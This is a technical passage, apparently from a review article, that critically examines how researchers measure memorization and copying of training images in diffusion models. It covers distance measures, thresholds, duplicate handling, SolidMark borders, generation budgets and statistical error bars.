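$$d(\text{car photo},\text{tree photo})\le d(\text{car photo},\text{generated})+d(\text{generated},\text{tree photo})$$

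If both distances on the right are small, the two photographs must also be close to each other, although they have nothing in common. To solve this, the researchers split each embedding into chunks, compared corresponding chunks and kept the highest similarity. One chunk can then match the car and another the tree. This worked slightly better than SSCD on average, but they used SSCD for Stable Diffusion because it was much faster.

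Before turning to Stable Diffusion, "Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?" examines a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The model generated 1,000 pictures in each of 100 categories. None had an SSCD similarity above 0.65 to a training image, and none was an exact copy. The highest similarities occurred in categories such as theatre curtains and bananas, whose training images also closely resemble one another, so a high similarity can come from a uniform subject rather than copying.

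In a test of Stable Diffusion 1.4, researchers generated pictures from 9,000 random captions in a collection of 12 million training images, then searched the whole collection for the closest match to each picture. About 170 pictures, or 1.88%, had a similarity above 0.5, and the researchers saw significant copying among these. Prompts containing "Canvas Wall Art Print" produced one particular sofa from the training data about 20% of the time. Prompts for Hokusai's *Great Wave* reproduced the shape of the wave even after the researchers removed most of the words.

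None of the generated pictures matched the training image whose caption was used as the prompt. Comparing each picture only with that image, as Nasr and colleagues did with their targets, would have revealed no copying. Training images matched with a score above 0.5 had 34.1 copies each on average, compared with 11.6 for a random image from the collection.

The 1.88% is the share of generated pictures that scored above a similarity threshold, not a count of confirmed copies. The search probably missed a lot of copying, because it covered only 12 million images, less than 0.6% of the training data. For instance, Stable Diffusion reproduced Munch's *The Scream*, which was in the training data but not in the part the researchers searched. On the other hand, captions from the training set may trigger more copying than other prompts would.

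### Where embeddings fail

An embedding may fail on images unlike those it was trained on. Nasr and colleagues found that neither CLIP nor SSIM, an older measure that compares brightness, contrast and structure, reliably identified memorized images when applied to the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10. Kriplani and colleagues advise using SSCD only on data that resemble its training images, such as large collections of web photographs.

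SSCD also makes mistakes on some common kinds of images. Pizzi and colleagues warn that it may match different photographs of the same landmark, that it is imprecise on images that contain only text, and that it can overlook a copy that fills only a small part of a collage. *MONET* (2026), an image dataset paper, used SSCD to remove 5.22 million near-duplicates that a simpler method had missed, but found that SSCD also wrongly matched images that shared a template.

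Di, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, tested several measures against human judgment. They generated 1,500 pictures from 300 prompts known to trigger copying in Stable Diffusion and labelled each by hand as a verbatim copy, a template copy or not memorized. The table gives the probability that a random picture of the first kind scores higher than a random picture of the second. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. MS-SSIM is a version of SSIM that compares images at several scales.

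| Comparison | SSIM | MS-SSIM | SSCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy against not memorized | 0.989 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Template copy against not memorized | 0.886 | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| Verbatim copy against template copy | 0.922 | 0.884 | 0.875 |

SSCD separated copies of either kind from other pictures better than the other two did, but it was the worst at telling the two kinds of copy apart. Di and colleagues conclude that small differing regions can mislead SSCD, and prefer MS-SSIM. But MS-SSIM's advantage in the last row is tiny. It did clearly better only at the cut-offs they chose, where it classified 91% of these pictures correctly, compared with 83% for SSCD.

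### What ought to count as a copy

A distance measure cannot determine which kind of copying matters. A pixel-level copy matches one training image almost everywhere, while a layout-level copy repeats the objects or composition of a training image without matching its pixels. Chen, Liu and Xu (2024) describe in *Towards Memorization-Free Diffusion Models* how a model can reassemble shifted, scaled or cropped parts of training images, which leaves a large pixel distance to every original.

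Nasr and colleagues count only pixel-level copies, so Stable Diffusion's new portrait of Barack Obama is not memorized by their definition. The main argument for this strict view is that a match across a whole detailed picture identifies a particular training image and is unlikely to be a coincidence. The definition suits cases where the harm comes from a model disclosing a specific picture, such as a patient's medical photograph, or copying a photographer's picture in full. Nasr and colleagues call it intentionally conservative and accept that new, recognizable pictures of a person could still harm that person's privacy.

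Somepalli and colleagues count copied objects because disputes over intellectual property are likely to concern them. If a model puts a copied cartoon character in front of a new background, the character's owner has much the same complaint as if the background had been copied too. Pixel distance would miss this case. But counting copied objects makes the boundary of replication vaguer. Somepalli and colleagues acknowledge that how much similarity counts as replication is subjective, and may depend on the observer and on how varied the subject is.

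Templates are harder to judge because many training images share the same layout. When Di and colleagues generated 20 pictures from a single prompt, the pictures matched up to 17 different training images, so it makes little sense to ask which one the model copied or how many duplicates that one had. The researchers argue that the harm depends on which part of the picture recurs, since a common background matters much less than a copyrighted object. Their method separates foreground from background and compares each with the training image. *Finding DoRI* (2025) applied this split, using SSCD as the measure, to prompts known to produce template copies. The share counted as memorized was 7% for comparisons of whole images with the original training image and 14% for comparisons of foregrounds alone. *From Modes to Memories* also scores each location in the image separately, because a score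 for the whole image does not show where the memorization is.

The Obama portrait does not count as copied under Somepalli and colleagues' definition either, unless his face appears identically in some training image. The possible harm here is that anyone can generate new pictures of him, and measuring it would require testing whether generated faces are recognizable as particular people. It is fair to call the portrait "not memorized" when asking whether a photograph leaked, but that does not settle whether people can use the model to misuse someone's likeness.

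### Brain scans and 3D shapes

Medical images need a different distance because they look alike; scans of different brains, for example, share the same outline and differ only in fine anatomical detail. In *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models*, Scardace, Puglisi and colleagues (2025) developed an embedding called DeepSSIM. They aligned a real scan with a generated one and calculated their SSIM. They then flipped or rotated the scans or changed their contrast, and trained a network so that the cosine similarity of the two embeddings matched the SSIM of the aligned pair. They used only alterations that preserve anatomy, since others could teach the network to treat different brains as the same.

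Three experts labelled 13,170 pairs of real and generated scans as duplicates, similar or different. On aligned pairs, plain SSIM matched their labels with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 99.98%. Random flips, rotations and contrast changes lowered its score to 30%. In both tests, DeepSSIM scored about 81% and a method based on SSCD scored about 30%. On the aligned pairs, the SSCD-based method found every duplicate, but only 29% of the pairs it flagged were duplicates.

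Part of this gap may come from the cut-offs, which the researchers tuned on brain scans for DeepSSIM but took from earlier work for the SSCD method. The cut-offs do not explain the whole gap, because DeepSSIM also did better on a measure of how well the three groups separate, which uses no cut-offs. On aligned pairs, DeepSSIM scored 0.35 and the SSCD method 0.06, where the maximum is 1.

Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, show that changing the embedding can change whether a model appears to memorize. They trained an image generator on 50,000 pictures of 3D objects and calculated a score that is negative, indicating memorization, when generated images tend to be closer to the training set than held-out images are. The score was −8.71 with SSCD and +8.58 with another embedding, DINOv2. For a generator of 3D shapes, SSCD gave +2.49, while a distance that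 compares the shapes' silhouettes from ten viewpoints gave −5.60. They trusted the silhouette distance because, in a separate test on 133 generated shapes, it was the most accurate of seven distances at finding the training shape that people recognized as the original.

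## Where the threshold is set and what it changes

A threshold that works well in one experiment can fail in another that uses the same distance. Nasr and colleagues found only near-copies on Stable Diffusion with a threshold of 0.15, but on CIFAR-10 even a threshold of 0.05 selected mostly images of blue skies and green landscapes.

One reason is the number of comparisons. The researchers generated each Stable Diffusion picture from the caption of a known training image, so they could measure its distance to that one image. A chance match with one particular image is unlikely, and their filter had already discarded pictures that did not recur. The CIFAR-10 models took no captions, so the researchers searched all 50,000 training images for the closest one to each picture. They trained 16 models, each on a random half of those images, and generated 65,536 pictures with each. Searching for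 matches to these million or so pictures takes about 52 billion comparisons, so some plain pictures will come very close to a training image by coincidence. CIFAR-10 images are also tiny, with only 3,072 values each, so two pictures have much less detail in which to differ.

### Comparing with the neighbours

Nasr and colleagues replaced the fixed threshold with a relative one, which tests whether the nearest training image is unusually close for the picture in question. Let $\hat x$ be the generated picture, $x$ its nearest training image and $S$ the set of the $n$ training images closest to $\hat x$. The average distance to the images in $S$ shows how close training images normally come to this picture. Dividing by that average gives the relative distance:

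$$\ell_{\text{rel}}(\hat x,x)=\frac{\ell(\hat x,x)}{\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y\in S}\ell(\hat x,y)}$$

Without the constant $\alpha$, the result would be 1 if all $n$ images were equally close, and near 0 if one was much closer than the rest. Nasr and colleagues set $n$ to 50 and $\alpha$ to 0.5. This value of $\alpha$ doubles every result, so a relative distance of 1 means the nearest image is half as far away as the average of the 50.

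Their two example pictures, the sky at 0.06 from its nearest training image and the copy at 0.07, show why relative distance helps. If the sky's 50 neighbours were 0.07 away on average, its relative distance would be 0.06 / (0.5 × 0.07) = 1.71. If the copy's other 49 neighbours were all 0.2 away, the average would be 0.197 and the relative distance would be 0.07 / (0.5 × 0.197) = 0.71. Any fixed threshold high enough to include the copy also includes the sky, but any cut-off between 0.71 and 1.71 on the relative distance would separate them.

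The constant $\alpha$ is redundant with the cut-off, because doubling $\alpha$ halves every relative distance, which has the same effect as doubling the cut-off. Nasr and colleagues give no cut-off alongside the formula, so readers cannot work out from $\alpha=0.5$ alone how much closer the nearest image had to be. They do report that the results were not sensitive to $\alpha$ or $n$, which is mildly reassuring because changing $\alpha$ with a fixed cut-off amounts to moving the threshold.

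With this method they found 1,280 training images among the million generated pictures, or about 2.5% of CIFAR-10. They counted each training image once, however often the models reproduced it, and counted duplicates of the same picture as one. They also published all 1,280, so readers can check the matches by eye.

The relative distance depends on the whole training set as well as on the two pictures being compared. The same generated picture can therefore count as a copy of a photograph in one training set but not in another that contains more similar photographs. If a model memorized a photograph of a plain blue sky, this method would probably miss it, because dozens of other skies would be nearly as close.

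Hasegawa and Yasuda (2025), in *Quantifying the Ease of Reproducing Training Data in Unconditional Diffusion Models*, found a hint that the list of 1,280 is incomplete. They trained their own model on CIFAR-10 and estimated what share of the possible random starts leads to each training image. For each image, they placed points in a small sphere around it, ran the generation process backwards to noise and measured how much the sphere expanded. The 1,280 images had significantly higher expansion rates than unlisted images. But some unlisted images had high rates too, often pictures of a single colour or of a small object against a simple background. The researchers could not explain this. The relative distance may have missed memorized images of this kind, or plain pictures may have higher expansion rates whether or not the model memorized them.

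Plain pictures can also cause the opposite error. The false positives that Kriplani and colleagues found among their ten closest CIFAR-10 matches came from the relative distance, with the same values of $n$ and $\alpha$, and they appeared both with and without tiles. For example, suppose a blurry grey picture is 0.01 from a training image of almost the same shade, and its 50 neighbours are 0.05 away on average. Its relative distance is 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.05) = 0.4, lower than that of the real copy. Kriplani and colleagues do not count such pictures as memorized, because they reproduce no feature specific to one training image, and a ratio of distances cannot test for that. They checked only the top ten of 5,000 generated pictures, so their check does not show how many of the 1,280 matches are wrong.

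### What "one third" means

A simpler relative rule compares only two distances. If $d_1$ is the distance from a generated picture to its nearest training image and $d_2$ is the distance to the second nearest, the picture counts as memorized when

$$d_1<\kappa\,d_2$$

TaeHo Yoon and colleagues introduced the rule in 2023. Gu, Du and colleagues (2023) report in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* that setting $\kappa$ to one third matches people's judgments of memorization well.

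Later papers apply "one third" to different quantities. Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026), in *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, follow Gu and colleagues in applying it to plain distances. Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference*, compare squared distances and say that researchers often use one third for images. If $d_1^2$ is one third of $d_2^2$, then $d_1$ is $1/\sqrt3$ of $d_2$, or about 0.577. Elgorni and Lucibello (2026), in *A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory*, use this equivalent cut-off of $1/\sqrt3$ for plain distances. These three papers and the one by Gu and colleagues all cite Yoon and colleagues.

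| Paper | Distances compared | Cut-off as written | Cut-off on plain distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | plain | 1/3 | 0.333 |
| Gegenfurtner and colleagues | squared | often 1/3 | 0.577 |
| Verma and colleagues | plain | 1/3 | 0.333 |
| Elgorni and Lucibello | plain | 1/√3 | 0.577 |

Fading one training image into another shows how much the cut-off matters. When the blend contains a share $w$ of the second image, its distance to the first image divided by its distance to the second is $w/(1-w)$. If no other training image is closer, a cut-off of 0.333 counts the blend as a copy of the first image until the second makes up 25% of it. A cut-off of 0.577 still counts it as a copy when the second makes up 36%.

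Using squared instead of plain distances could change whether Nasr and colleagues' example of a real copy counts as one. If its second-nearest training image was exactly 0.2 away, the ratio of plain distances was 0.07 / 0.2 = 0.35, which is just above the one-third threshold and narrowly fails. Squaring the distances lowers the ratio to about 0.12, which easily passes.

Neither cut-off has much theoretical justification. Gegenfurtner and colleagues call the constant somewhat arbitrary and hope for a principled way to choose it for each dataset. They also note that distances between points tend to become more alike in higher dimensions, which makes their ratio harder to interpret. A ratio that matches human judgment on small images may therefore not match it on large ones.

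Gu and colleagues found no copies among 10,000 pictures from a model trained on all of CIFAR-10, the dataset from which Nasr and colleagues extracted 1,280 images. The two results are compatible because Nasr and colleagues generated about a hundred times as many pictures, used different models and compared each nearest image with 50 neighbours instead of one. CIFAR-10 also contains many duplicates, and Gu and colleagues' rule cannot detect copies of duplicated images.

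### Why duplicates hide copies

If a training set contains the same picture twice, any generated picture is equally far from both. When those two are its nearest training images, $d_1=d_2$, so the condition $d_1<\kappa d_2$ becomes $d_1<\kappa d_1$, which is false for every $\kappa$ below 1. Even a perfect copy fails, since 0 is not less than 0. Gegenfurtner and colleagues use "less than or equal to", so a perfect copy would pass their version, but a copy off by one brightness level in a single pixel would not. They acknowledge that duplicates make the rule meaningless and that CIFAR-10 contains duplicates.

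Near-duplicates cause almost as much trouble. If two versions of a picture are a distance $r$ apart, the triangle inequality gives $d_2\le d_1+r$. A generated picture can therefore pass only if

$$d_1<\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa}\,r$$

With $\kappa=1/3$ the limit is half of $r$, and with $\kappa=1/\sqrt3$ it is about 1.37 times $r$. If a training set contained both an original and a JPEG version 0.02 away, a generated copy would have to be within 0.01 of one of them to pass the stricter cut-off, or within 0.027 to pass the looser one. The generated portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, at 0.031, would fail both tests if its training photograph had such a near-duplicate.

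The rule works well for images that are far from all other training images but fails for images repeated in the dataset. This is a serious weakness, because memorized images are typically one of these two kinds, as *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* notes.

Averaging over 50 neighbours makes the test more tolerant of duplicated training images. If $m$ of the 50 neighbours of the earlier copy at 0.07 are identical versions of the same training image and the rest are at 0.2, the copy still counts under a cut-off of 1 when $m$ is 23 or less. At 24, the average distance is too small and the copy no longer counts. If the training set contains 50 or more identical versions, all the neighbours are equally close and the relative distance reaches its maximum of 2.

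The blind spot can also affect how researchers interpret other results. Verma and colleagues repeatedly added some noise to generated pictures and had the model remove it. Many runs settled on a stable picture that matched no single training image under the one-third rule. On CIFAR-10, some of these pictures were stripes or nearly a single colour, but others showed recognizable objects. A copy of a duplicated training image would also count as unmatched under this rule, although nothing suggests that such copies explain most of the cases.

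If a CIFAR-10 picture has one duplicate, a random subset of 1,000 images that contains the picture has only a 2% chance of also containing the duplicate, whereas the full dataset always contains both. The rule therefore misses more copies on larger training sets, which exaggerates how quickly memorization falls as the training set grows. The effect is probably small, since most CIFAR-10 images have no duplicate.

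The obvious remedy is to remove duplicates before training. An auditor of a model someone else trained could instead skip any neighbour that shows the same picture as the nearest image, but identifying those neighbours requires a fixed threshold, which the relative rule was meant to avoid.

### Reading the threshold from a histogram

Pham also cites Yoon and colleagues, but uses a fixed threshold on the distance to the nearest training image and chooses its value from the data. The procedure is to generate four times as many pictures as there are training images and measure each picture's distance to its nearest training image. A histogram of these distances can have two peaks, with copies on the left and new pictures on the right. The threshold goes in the valley between them.

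Duplicates do not cause this approach to miss copies, because it does not use the second-nearest image. The count is also stable near the threshold. Moving the threshold changes the count by the number of pictures whose distances lie between the old and new values, and there are few such pictures in a valley.

Pham makes a second histogram, of each generated picture's distance to the nearest other generated picture, and again sets the threshold in the valley. This separates pictures that the model generates repeatedly from those it generates only once. Pham calls a picture spurious if it recurs among the generated pictures but matches no training image. A recurring picture that narrowly misses the threshold for a training match therefore counts as spurious, so a stricter threshold for memorization can increase the number of spurious pictures without any change in the model.

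The method needs two clear peaks, which models do not always produce. A model that copies nothing has no left-hand peak. If copies are very rare, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment with 1,280 matches in a million pictures, the peak may be too small to see. Two peaks also don't prove copying, since a dataset with many plain skies and many detailed photographs could produce a group of small distances without any memorization.

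The threshold also depends partly on human judgment, not only on the valley. For a dataset of church photographs, Pham inspected pictures by eye and chose a much stricter threshold, so that one value would work for every size of training set. This is a reasonable way to avoid false matches.

### Testing memory with grey borders

Kriplani and colleagues designed SolidMark to avoid measuring the distance between pictures. Before training, they add a border, usually 16 pixels wide, to every training image. Each border has its own shade of grey, drawn uniformly at random between 0 (black) and 1 (white). After training, they give the model the picture and its caption and have it fill in the border. If the average brightness of the new border is within δ of the true shade, the image counts as memorized.

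The shade is unrelated to the picture's content, so a model can't infer it from general knowledge of what pictures look like, and plain pictures have no built-in advantage. The method also tests any chosen training image directly, without waiting for the model to generate it by chance. But it works only for images that had a border during training. And because the model receives the rest of the picture, reproducing the border correctly does not show that an outsider could extract the image.

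For one test, Kriplani and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 5,000 bordered web images. At the loosest threshold, δ = 0.1, they counted 1,085 images as memorized, more than a fifth of the training set. The count fell to 557 at 0.05 and 68 at 0.005.

Most of these matches are probably luck. If the model guesses a shade without remembering anything, the guess is right whenever the true shade falls within δ on either side of it. That range has a width of 2δ, except near black and white, where part of it falls outside the scale. If the guesses are also uniform, the chance of a match is

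$$1-(1-\delta)^2=2\delta-\delta^2$$

For 5,000 images, this gives the following numbers:

| Threshold δ | Reported as memorized | Expected by chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,085 | 950 | 135 |
| 0.05 | 557 | 488 | 69 |
| 0.005 | 68 | 50 | 18 |

If the model always guessed medium grey, chance would give 1,000, 500 and 50, assuming one query for each of the 5,000 training images. Kriplani and colleagues say they evaluated either 5,000 or 10,000 samples at a time, and this training set had only 5,000 images. With 10,000 queries, chance would give about 1,900, 975 and 100, so the model would have done far worse than guessing.

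The differences are somewhat larger than luck alone would usually produce. The three counts would typically vary by about 28, 21 and 7 by chance, and each exceeds its expected value by at least two and a half times that amount. The model therefore seems to have remembered borders for between 0.4% and 3% of the images, not 22%. Kriplani and colleagues acknowledge that lucky guesses produce false positives, but the counts they report include them.

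Chance could fully account for several of their other results, which therefore show no sign of memorized borders. They tested a model trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, to show that SolidMark works on models without captions. The counts for 5,000 images were 924, 466 and 37, all slightly below chance. They also trained a model from scratch and tested 1,000 images that each occurred ten times in its training set. SolidMark counted 176, 91 and 9 of them as memorized, while chance would give 190, 98 and 10.

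Another experiment seemed to show that SolidMark detects the effect of duplication, but the scoring alone could explain the result. The researchers included some images two to five times, gave each copy a border of a different shade, and queried each image ten times. They counted an image as memorized if any answer matched any of its borders. At δ = 0.005, the share counted as memorized rose from 10% for two copies to 36% for five. Each extra copy adds another shade that a guess can match, and ten independent guesses would succeed for about 18% of images with two borders and 39% of images with five. For images with three copies, the reported share fell from 60% at δ = 0.05 to 56% at δ = 0.1. Loosening the threshold can't lower the count for the same set of answers, so either the figures come from separate runs or one of them is wrong.

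The evidence that SolidMark responds to exact pixels is stronger. Kriplani and colleagues cropped, rotated or blurred the pictures before asking the model for the borders. At δ = 0.005, the unaltered pictures gave a count of 68, compared with 50 expected by chance. The 13 altered versions of the test gave counts between 42 and 62, averaging 51. The small excess over chance disappeared when the pictures changed slightly, as one would expect if the model had linked the borders to exact pixel patterns.

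### When a mitigation seems to help and hurt

Kriplani and colleagues also used SolidMark to test methods meant to reduce memorization by changing the caption when the model generates an image. The table shows how three of these methods changed the number of images reported as memorized.

| Change to the caption | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in its numerical encoding | 0% | −5.83% | −3.64% |
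| Random words replaced or added | +0.56% | −1.82% | +5.45% |
| Random numbers added | −2.81% | −6.56% | 0% |

Replacing or adding random words seems to increase memorization at two thresholds and reduce it at the third. The effect of repeating a word from the caption also reversed, from a 2.91% fall at δ = 0.05 to a 1.82% rise at δ = 0.005. These reversals probably mean very little. The percentages at δ = 0.005 are all multiples of 1/55, which suggests that the count without mitigation was 55. The reported 5.45% rise would then be three images, while chance alone would typically move the count by about seven.

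Kriplani and colleagues conclude that none of the methods significantly reduced pixel-level memorization. Their data can't really support this, because most of the count comes from guesses that no mitigation could remove. At δ = 0.05, a method that eliminated every remembered border would lower the count by only about 12%. The 6.56% fall could therefore mean that adding random numbers removed half of the real memorization, or it could be noise. Kriplani and colleagues also suggest that changing the caption matters little when the model can see the picture itself. That is plausible, but it would make SolidMark a poor test of methods meant to stop a caption from triggering a copy.

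Earlier work had reported that the same methods reduced memorization by 4% to 16%, measured by the 95th percentile of SSCD similarity. A percentile fixes the share of pictures and gives the similarity at that point, whereas the usual procedure fixes a similarity threshold and counts the pictures above it. Using a percentile can hide a real improvement. Suppose 4% of a model's pictures are exact copies, and a mitigation turns them into loose resemblances that are still more similar to training images than the other 96% are. The 95th percentile would not change. Kriplani and colleagues therefore recommend counting pictures at several thresholds, which is good advice as long as one subtracts the matches expected by chance at each threshold.

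### Results that survive a change of threshold

Which of two models memorizes more tends to depend less on the threshold than the counts do. Elgorni and Lucibello trained models on progressively smaller subsets of CIFAR-10 and generated 1,000 pictures with each. Their models fill in hidden pixel values instead of removing noise, and every value is a whole number, so it makes sense to count exact matches. They applied the nearest-neighbour rule with a cut-off of $1/\sqrt3$, and separately counted a picture as memorized if a given share of its values matched a training image exactly. The fraction of memorized pictures rose as the training set shrank, both under the nearest-neighbour rule and for every required share they tried.

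Gu and colleagues likewise report that the factors they studied, including training set size and network width, had the same relationship to memorization when they measured it in other ways.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues tested whether small random changes to a trained model's parameters reduce memorization. The changes lowered the share of memorized outputs at every cut-off. But the model was a toy that had learned only two numbers, −1.5 and 1.5, so the result is weak evidence about images.

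Results about when memorization begins depend more on the threshold. Verma and colleagues trained a model on 1,024 faces from CelebA. After 65,000 training steps, the model had started to pull nearby noisy pictures more strongly toward training images than toward held-out ones. With $\kappa$ at one third, the first generated copies appeared only after 90,000 steps. The researchers conclude that a model can store training images well before it starts to reproduce them. But with $\kappa$ at 0.577, the first copies could appear earlier and never later, so the 25,000-step gap depends partly on the threshold.

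Another of their results is less likely to depend on the cut-off. At one point in the training of a model on 4,096 faces, only 0.1% of newly generated pictures counted as copies. After 500 rounds of adding and removing noise, more than 30% did. A looser cut-off would probably raise both figures, but it would have to raise the first roughly 300-fold or more to close the gap.

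## How the numbers of generated and training images change the estimate

Two researchers who use the same distance measure and threshold can still report very different memorization figures for the same model if they generate different numbers of images or search different numbers of training images for matches.

### Two meanings of "memorization rate"

In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) trained small diffusion models on subsets of CIFAR-10, generated 500 images with each and counted the near-copies. A model trained on 200 images produced 401 near-copies of 128 different training images. Its memorization rate was therefore 80% as a share of generated images, or 64% as a share of training images.

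Papers measure memorization as either a share of generations or a share of training images. Verma and colleagues report the share of generations, and note that it does not measure how many distinct training images the model reproduces. Scardace and colleagues report the percentage of training images with at least one duplicate among the generations. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) describes two scores that measure these separately. The Average Memorization Score is the share of generations that match training images, which indicates how often a user would come across a copy. The Unique Memorization Score measures how many distinct training images the generations recover, which indicates how many people's pictures the model can expose.

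The two quantities respond differently to the generation budget $M$, the number of images someone generates to look for copies. Let $p_i$ be the chance that a single generation is a near-copy of training image $i$, and suppose that no generation copies two images at once. The expected share of near-copies is

$$\sum_i p_i$$

$M$ does not appear in this formula. A larger budget makes the estimate more precise but does not push it up or down.

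The expected number of distinct images does depend on $M$. One generation misses image $i$ with probability $1-p_i$, and $M$ independent generations all miss it with probability $(1-p_i)^M$. The expected number of images found is therefore

$$\sum_i\left(1-(1-p_i)^M\right)$$

If a model reproduces each of ten popular images once per 1,000 generations, and each of 10,000 rarer images once per million, copies of the popular images make up 1% of its output and copies of the rarer ones another 1%.

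| Generations | Share of near-copies | Popular images found | Rarer images found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 6 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 10 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2% | 10 | 952 |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 10 | 6,321 |
| 10,000,000 | 2% | 10 | 10,000 |

An audit with 1,000 generations would find about 16 memorized images, and an audit with ten million would find all 10,010. If the developer stopped the model from reproducing the ten popular images, the share of near-copies would halve, but an audit with a million generations would find almost as many memorized images as before.

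### Estimating the images not yet found

Real models also copy some training images more often than others. The table compares how many different images each of Majhi and Bagchi's models copied with how many would be expected if its near-copies were spread evenly across its training images. The last model trained three times as long as the others.

| Training images | Near-copies in 500 generations | Different images copied | Expected if spread evenly |
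|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 483 | 96 | 99 |
| 200 | 401 | 128 | 173 |
| 500 | 103 | 74 | 93 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 21 | 24 |

The gap is clearest for the model with 200 training images, which must have produced some of them much more often than others.

A fixed number of generations also limits how much of a larger training set an audit can find copies of. Even if every generation were a copy and the model copied all training images equally often, 500 generations would include copies of only about 316 of 500 training images, or 394 of 1,000. The percentage found would fall as the training set grew, although the model copied just as much. Keeping the number of generations per training image constant avoids this problem. Scardace and colleagues, for instance, generated 30 pictures from each training image's own prompt, but their percentage still depends on the choice of 30. If a prompt reproduces its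 image 2% of the time, the probability of at least one copy is 45% with 30 pictures and 87% with 100.

Research on language models offers a way to estimate how many memorized items a search has missed. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports that the number of distinct memorized passages kept growing almost linearly even after models had generated several hundred billion tokens (short pieces of text). The rate at which a model produced memorized text poorly predicted the total amount it had memorized. With enough data, the researchers could extrapolate the number of distinct passages with a Good–Turing estimator, which uses how often each item has appeared. In its simplest form, it estimates the chance that the next copy will be a new one by dividing the number of items seen exactly once by the total number of copies seen.

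The same method would work for images. In the imaginary model above, 100,000 generations would contain about 2,000 near-copies, and about 905 training images would have appeared exactly once. The next near-copy would then have a 45% chance of matching a training image that the audit had not yet found, a clear sign that the list is far from complete.

### Error bars, and what finding no copies means

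If the generations are independent, the number of near-copies follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $M$ tosses of a biased coin. An observed share $f$ has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{M}}$$

and the true share usually lies within two standard errors of $f$. For the model with 401 near-copies in 500 generations, this gives 80% plus or minus 3.6 percentage points. For the one with 24 it gives 4.8% plus or minus 1.9 points, so the true share could be twice as high at one end of the range as at the other. Majhi and Bagchi also trained two models on 1,000 images with different random seeds, which produced 2 and 6 near-copies. If the two models had the same true share, eight copies would still split at least that unevenly about 29% of the time.

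This formula gives error bars that are too small when many generations share a caption, because a caption that triggers copying tends to trigger it repeatedly. To learn how often typical captions produce copies, it is better to generate one picture for each of 10,000 captions than 500 pictures for each of 20 captions.

Verma and colleagues estimate their uncertainty with a bootstrap. They draw $M$ pictures at random from the $M$ they evaluated, allowing repeats, and recalculate the share of copies. They do this 1,000 times to see how much the share varies. For a share, this gives nearly the same answer as the binomial formula. But if the original pictures include no copies, neither does any resample, and the error bar has zero width. The bootstrap is also unsuitable for the number of distinct images, because a resample leaves out about 37% of the original pictures and so tends to have fewer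 distinct copies.

Finding no copies still puts an upper limit on the share of generations that are copies. If that share is $f$, the chance of finding none in $M$ generations is $(1-f)^M$, which falls to 5% when $f$ is about $3/M$. So after $M$ generations without a copy, the share is below about $3/M$ with 95% confidence. By the same calculation, it takes about three million generations to have a 95% chance of seeing a particular image that appears once per million.

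Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, generated 100,000 images with each of 41 models and searched for copies using Nasr and colleagues' relative distance. They found strong evidence of exact copying by most of the models trained on CIFAR-10, but no conclusive pixel-level copies from the 28 models trained on three larger datasets. If none of the 100,000 images from one of those 28 models was a near-copy, near-copies probably make up less than 0.003% of that model's output, or one in 33,000.

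This puts a strong limit on how often the model copies, but a much weaker one on how many different training images it can copy. If a model reproduced each of 1,000 training images once per 100 million generations, a sample of 100,000 generated images would contain one copy on average, and 37% of such samples would contain none.

The limit also covers only copies of the training images that were searched. Majhi and Bagchi trained their model on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, but they compared its 500 pictures with only 2,000 of those images and found no near-copies. The limit of $3/500$, or 0.6%, therefore applies to copies of 4% of the training set. If the model copied all its training images equally often, near-copies could make up as much as 15% of its output without contradicting this result. Other studies of CIFAR-10 suggest that the real figure is far lower.

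### Ten near-identical pictures in 500

The rule that Nasr and colleagues used for Stable Diffusion and Imagen flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 pictures were near-identical to one another. The binomial distribution gives the chance that a memorized image passes, depending on how often its caption produces a copy:

| Copies per generation | Average copies in 500 | Chance of at least 10 | Chance of at least 1 |
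|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5 | 0.03% | 92% |
| 1% | 5 | 3% | 99.3% |
| 2% | 10 | 54% | over 99.9% |
| 4% | 20 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

So the rule detects images that the model reproduces at least 4% of the time when given their captions, and misses nearly all of those it reproduces 1% of the time or less. If the model reproduces an image 1% of the time, a user who tried its caption a few hundred times would very probably get a copy, but the published count would most likely omit that image.

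The true chances of passing are probably somewhat lower than those in the table. The rule requires every pair in the group of ten to be near-identical, and two copies can both be close to the original without being that close to each other.

The filter requires ten similar generations because it has to detect a copy from repetition alone, and Nasr and colleagues found that looking for groups produced fewer false alarms than looking for pairs. An auditor who has the training images can compare every generation with them directly, so one match may be enough.

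A threshold of ten matches has this meaning only when 500 images are generated per caption. With 1,000 images per caption and the same threshold, an image that comes up 1% of the time would pass about half the time instead of 3% of the time. Requiring 20 matches would keep the standard the same. Raising both numbers together also makes the rule more precise, since fewer images would pass or fail by luck.

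### Why the best match keeps improving

Many audits count a training image as memorized if any generation comes close enough to it. If a single generation matches with probability $q$, at least one of $M$ independent generations matches with probability $1-(1-q)^M$. This holds whether the match comes from copying or coincidence, so with enough generations, false matches become likely too.

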